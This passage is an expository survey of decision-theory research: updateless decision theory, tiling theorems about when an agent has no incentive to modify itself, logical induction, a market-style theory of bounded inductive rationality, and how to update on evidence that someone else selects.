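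Demski and colleagues study this because of its bearing on AI safety. A designer who gives a system a safeguard also needs the system to have no incentive to remove it. The same definition covers people deciding whether to trust an AI system's decisions, and an AI system with no incentive to stop people from modifying it. Demski and colleagues present their theorems as mathematical sketches and say they are still far from yielding practical advice on any of this.

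They work with two versions of updateless decision theory, both due to Wei Dai. The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses its response to each observation separately, while the later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at once, meaning a response to every possible observation.

The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets 10 dollars for pressing green twice, 5 dollars for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and picks green both times. UDT 1.0 picks red if it thinks the probability q that its other self picks green is below one third, because the expected payoff from green, 10q, is then less than the expected payoff from red, 5(1 − q).

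Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For UDT 1.1, it follows almost immediately that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it. For example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and then act as the rewiring would have made it act.

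Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. Following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, they want results that allow for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do.

Their main theorem is about UDT 1.0. Suppose the agent makes one choice in the morning and another in the evening, and one of its morning options would force its evening choice to be b. The proof compares this option with leaving the evening choice open:

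1. Forcing b is worth the same as an ordinary morning action, given that the agent will choose b in the evening anyway. This is again a fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of morning and evening choices.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best morning action, given that in the evening the agent will choose whatever completes the best pair. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".
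4. The evening choice that completes the best pair is also the one that looks best by itself. This assumption excludes problems like the two buttons.
5. The agent is certain that it will choose what looks best in the evening, so supposing this changes nothing.

The agent therefore never strictly prefers to force its evening choice. The theorem also assumes that a self-modification changes only one response and can't force further modifications.

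Step 3 is the strongest assumption. Suppose the agent expects a value of 0.7 if it takes evening option b, and less if it takes any other option. Step 3 requires it to value "whatever my calculation picks" at 0.7 or more, even though it hasn't done the calculation. If it doubted the calculation slightly and valued the outcome at 0.65, it would gain by forcing b now. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. It is close to Diffractor's assumption about "whatever I do", so both arguments use the same kind of trust when the agent reasons about a choice it hasn't yet made.

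The theorem also requires the agent's probabilities to describe one another. Demski and colleagues mention the open-interval probabilities of Christiano and his co-authors as one way to make sense of this, but no program can compute those probabilities.

### Adapting updateless choice to a bounded reasoner

Demski and colleagues look for a more realistic version of updateless decision theory. They start from logical induction but find that it lacks two things the theory needs.

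Demski and colleagues would like an agent to act on its later, better beliefs unless it has a specific reason not to. This is a sensible starting point, since a logical inductor's first prices are close to arbitrary. Their example is a predictor that tosses a biased coin. On heads it asks you for 10 dollars, and on tails it gives you 100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, it lets you watch several practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay.

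A notion of observation is also missing. A reasoner who changes her mind by thinking hasn't observed anything new, so Demski and colleagues propose treating her whole list of prices as the observation. But today she has no price for a sentence stating all of tomorrow's prices, because it is far longer than any sentence she prices today.

Eisenstat suggested a way around this in unpublished work, which Demski and colleagues describe. On any day, traders deal in only finitely many sentences, and the reasoner can price the rest as she likes without violating the logical induction criterion. In Eisenstat's proposal, she uses this freedom to set her probability for A, given that tomorrow's price list will be Q, equal to the price of A in Q. The overnight change in her beliefs then has the form of an ordinary Bayesian update on learning that the price list is Q.

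This is van Fraassen's principle applied to a whole list of prices, and like that principle, it gives wrong answers for liar sentences. The rule survives only because no trader is yet betting on sentences that long. It also allows a reasoner to be certain that her prices won't change, which Demski and colleagues consider unsatisfactory. They conjecture that further conditions would give a tiling theorem for a reasoner with limited computing time.

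According to LessWrong's page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (last edited by Demski in May 2026), updateless agents in some sense do not learn. The page also describes several later proposals that would let such an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on its evidence.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated manuscript, tries to weaken step 3 directly. It first shows that if step 3 fails by at most ε and the other steps hold exactly, the agent gains at most ε by modifying itself, because the proof uses step 3 only once. It then argues that the average error tends to zero if the agent faces the same choices repeatedly and each pair of choices has a stable average reward.

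To cover every such case, it makes the agent try all pairs of choices infinitely often, though less and less frequently. The agent doesn't have to modify itself to do this, since the fairness assumption lets it test a modification by acting as the modified agent would. The longer proofs need independent checking. Even if they are correct, they concern averages over many rounds, so they don't help an agent that will choose a successor only once.

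### Learning to choose without estimating untaken actions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid conditional estimates by applying the market idea to choices. In each round, an agent picks one of a set of options, estimates its reward, and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given.

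In place of traders there are hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates aren't higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and on those tests the total reward must have fallen short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit over the rounds where the agent rejects it.

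An agent can therefore ignore an attractive promise only if it has tried the recommendation and found that the promise was false.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n × i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without bound over time, but the amount paid to all hypotheses together in a round tends to zero.

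This agent solves the choice between 5 and 10 dollars. A hypothesis that recommends taking the 10 and predicts a reward of 1 can bid 1 once it has saved enough, which takes 31 rounds if it is second in the list. It then gets back what it pays, so it can keep bidding 1 forever. A hypothesis that predicts the 10 is worthless has no influence, because it never outbids anyone. One that recommends taking the 5 and predicts a reward of 1 loses 0.5 each time it wins the bidding. Even if it is first in the list, its allowance over the first million rounds is about 14.4, enough for at most 28 such losses. The agent still explores, but its mistakes become rarer.

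The agent can also handle an offer that leads a logically omniscient agent into contradiction. One option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew both rewards would know its own choice, and would then want to make the other one. But the second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so the agent comes to choose that option in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

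More generally, if an efficient program can always identify an option that pays at least some known amount when chosen, the agent eventually earns at least that much on average. So in Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, the agent learns to leave the smaller prize behind, because it wins the large prize whenever it does so. Garrabrant's exploring agent fails in a similar case because its predictor can't foresee the exploration.

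Oesterheld and colleagues considered maximising expected utility with a logical inductor instead, but rejected it because of the problem with untaken actions. Randomising over actions would fix this, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require it.

The new theory has a narrower aim than the tiling results. Its agent tries to maximise only the current round's reward, so it can't weigh the long-term effects of choosing a successor. The agent tests a hypothesis by doing what it recommends, so it risks irreversible mistakes, as any exploring agent does. The theory's guarantees hold only in the long run. It is an open question whether its requirements can be strengthened so that the agent's estimates become coherent, as a logical inductor's do.

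### When someone else selects the evidence

A later self usually deserves trust because it will have seen more evidence. It may deserve less trust if someone else selects that evidence, even if everything they report is true.

Suppose a source has tossed a fair coin twice and says truthfully that the first toss was heads. The probability that both were heads depends on how the source chose what to say:

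- If it always reports the first toss, the probability is 1/2.
- If it reports heads whenever it can, and picks at random when both were heads, the probability is 1/3.
- If it reports tails whenever it can, the probability is 1.

A Bayesian therefore has to update on the fact that the source made the statement, as well as on the statement itself. Demski argued in a 2020 post that this can be impossible for any computable reasoner, even when the source is easy to predict.

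Suppose a program computes the listener's probabilities, and she is certain that the source is truthful. Her probabilities for a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1, and she gives positive probability to every computable way the source might choose its statements. If the source recites the theorems of Peano arithmetic in a fixed order, the hypothesis that it will do this forever predicts everything she hears, so the probability of that hypothesis tends to 1. Once it passes one half, she must give every theorem a probability above one half, because she expects the source to state it eventually and to be right. She must therefore give every refutable sentence a probability below one half. But no program can do this, for the same reason that none can be logically omniscient.

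This result doesn't apply to a logical inductor because its prices don't have to be coherent on any particular day. It learns to promptly believe the theorems in any efficiently computable sequence, but it never prices every theorem above 50 cents on the same day.

A logical inductor's self-trust also holds when a source chooses what to add to the deductive process, since the theorems apply to any consistent deductive process. But this gives little protection against a source that withholds evidence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin every day and reports the result the next day only if it was heads. The deductive process contains only these reports, with no information about how the person chooses them.

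If the reasoner priced heads at 40 cents, a trader could exploit her by buying. He would gain 60 cents on each reported toss, which is about half of them, and lose at most 40 cents on each of the others. She can safely price heads at 90 cents, because a trader who sells at that price loses 10 cents on every reported toss and can never prove that the unreported ones were tails. She may expect a later price of 1 dollar for the reported half and 80 cents for the rest, which averages to 90 cents. Her present and later beliefs then agree, even though every unreported toss landed tails.
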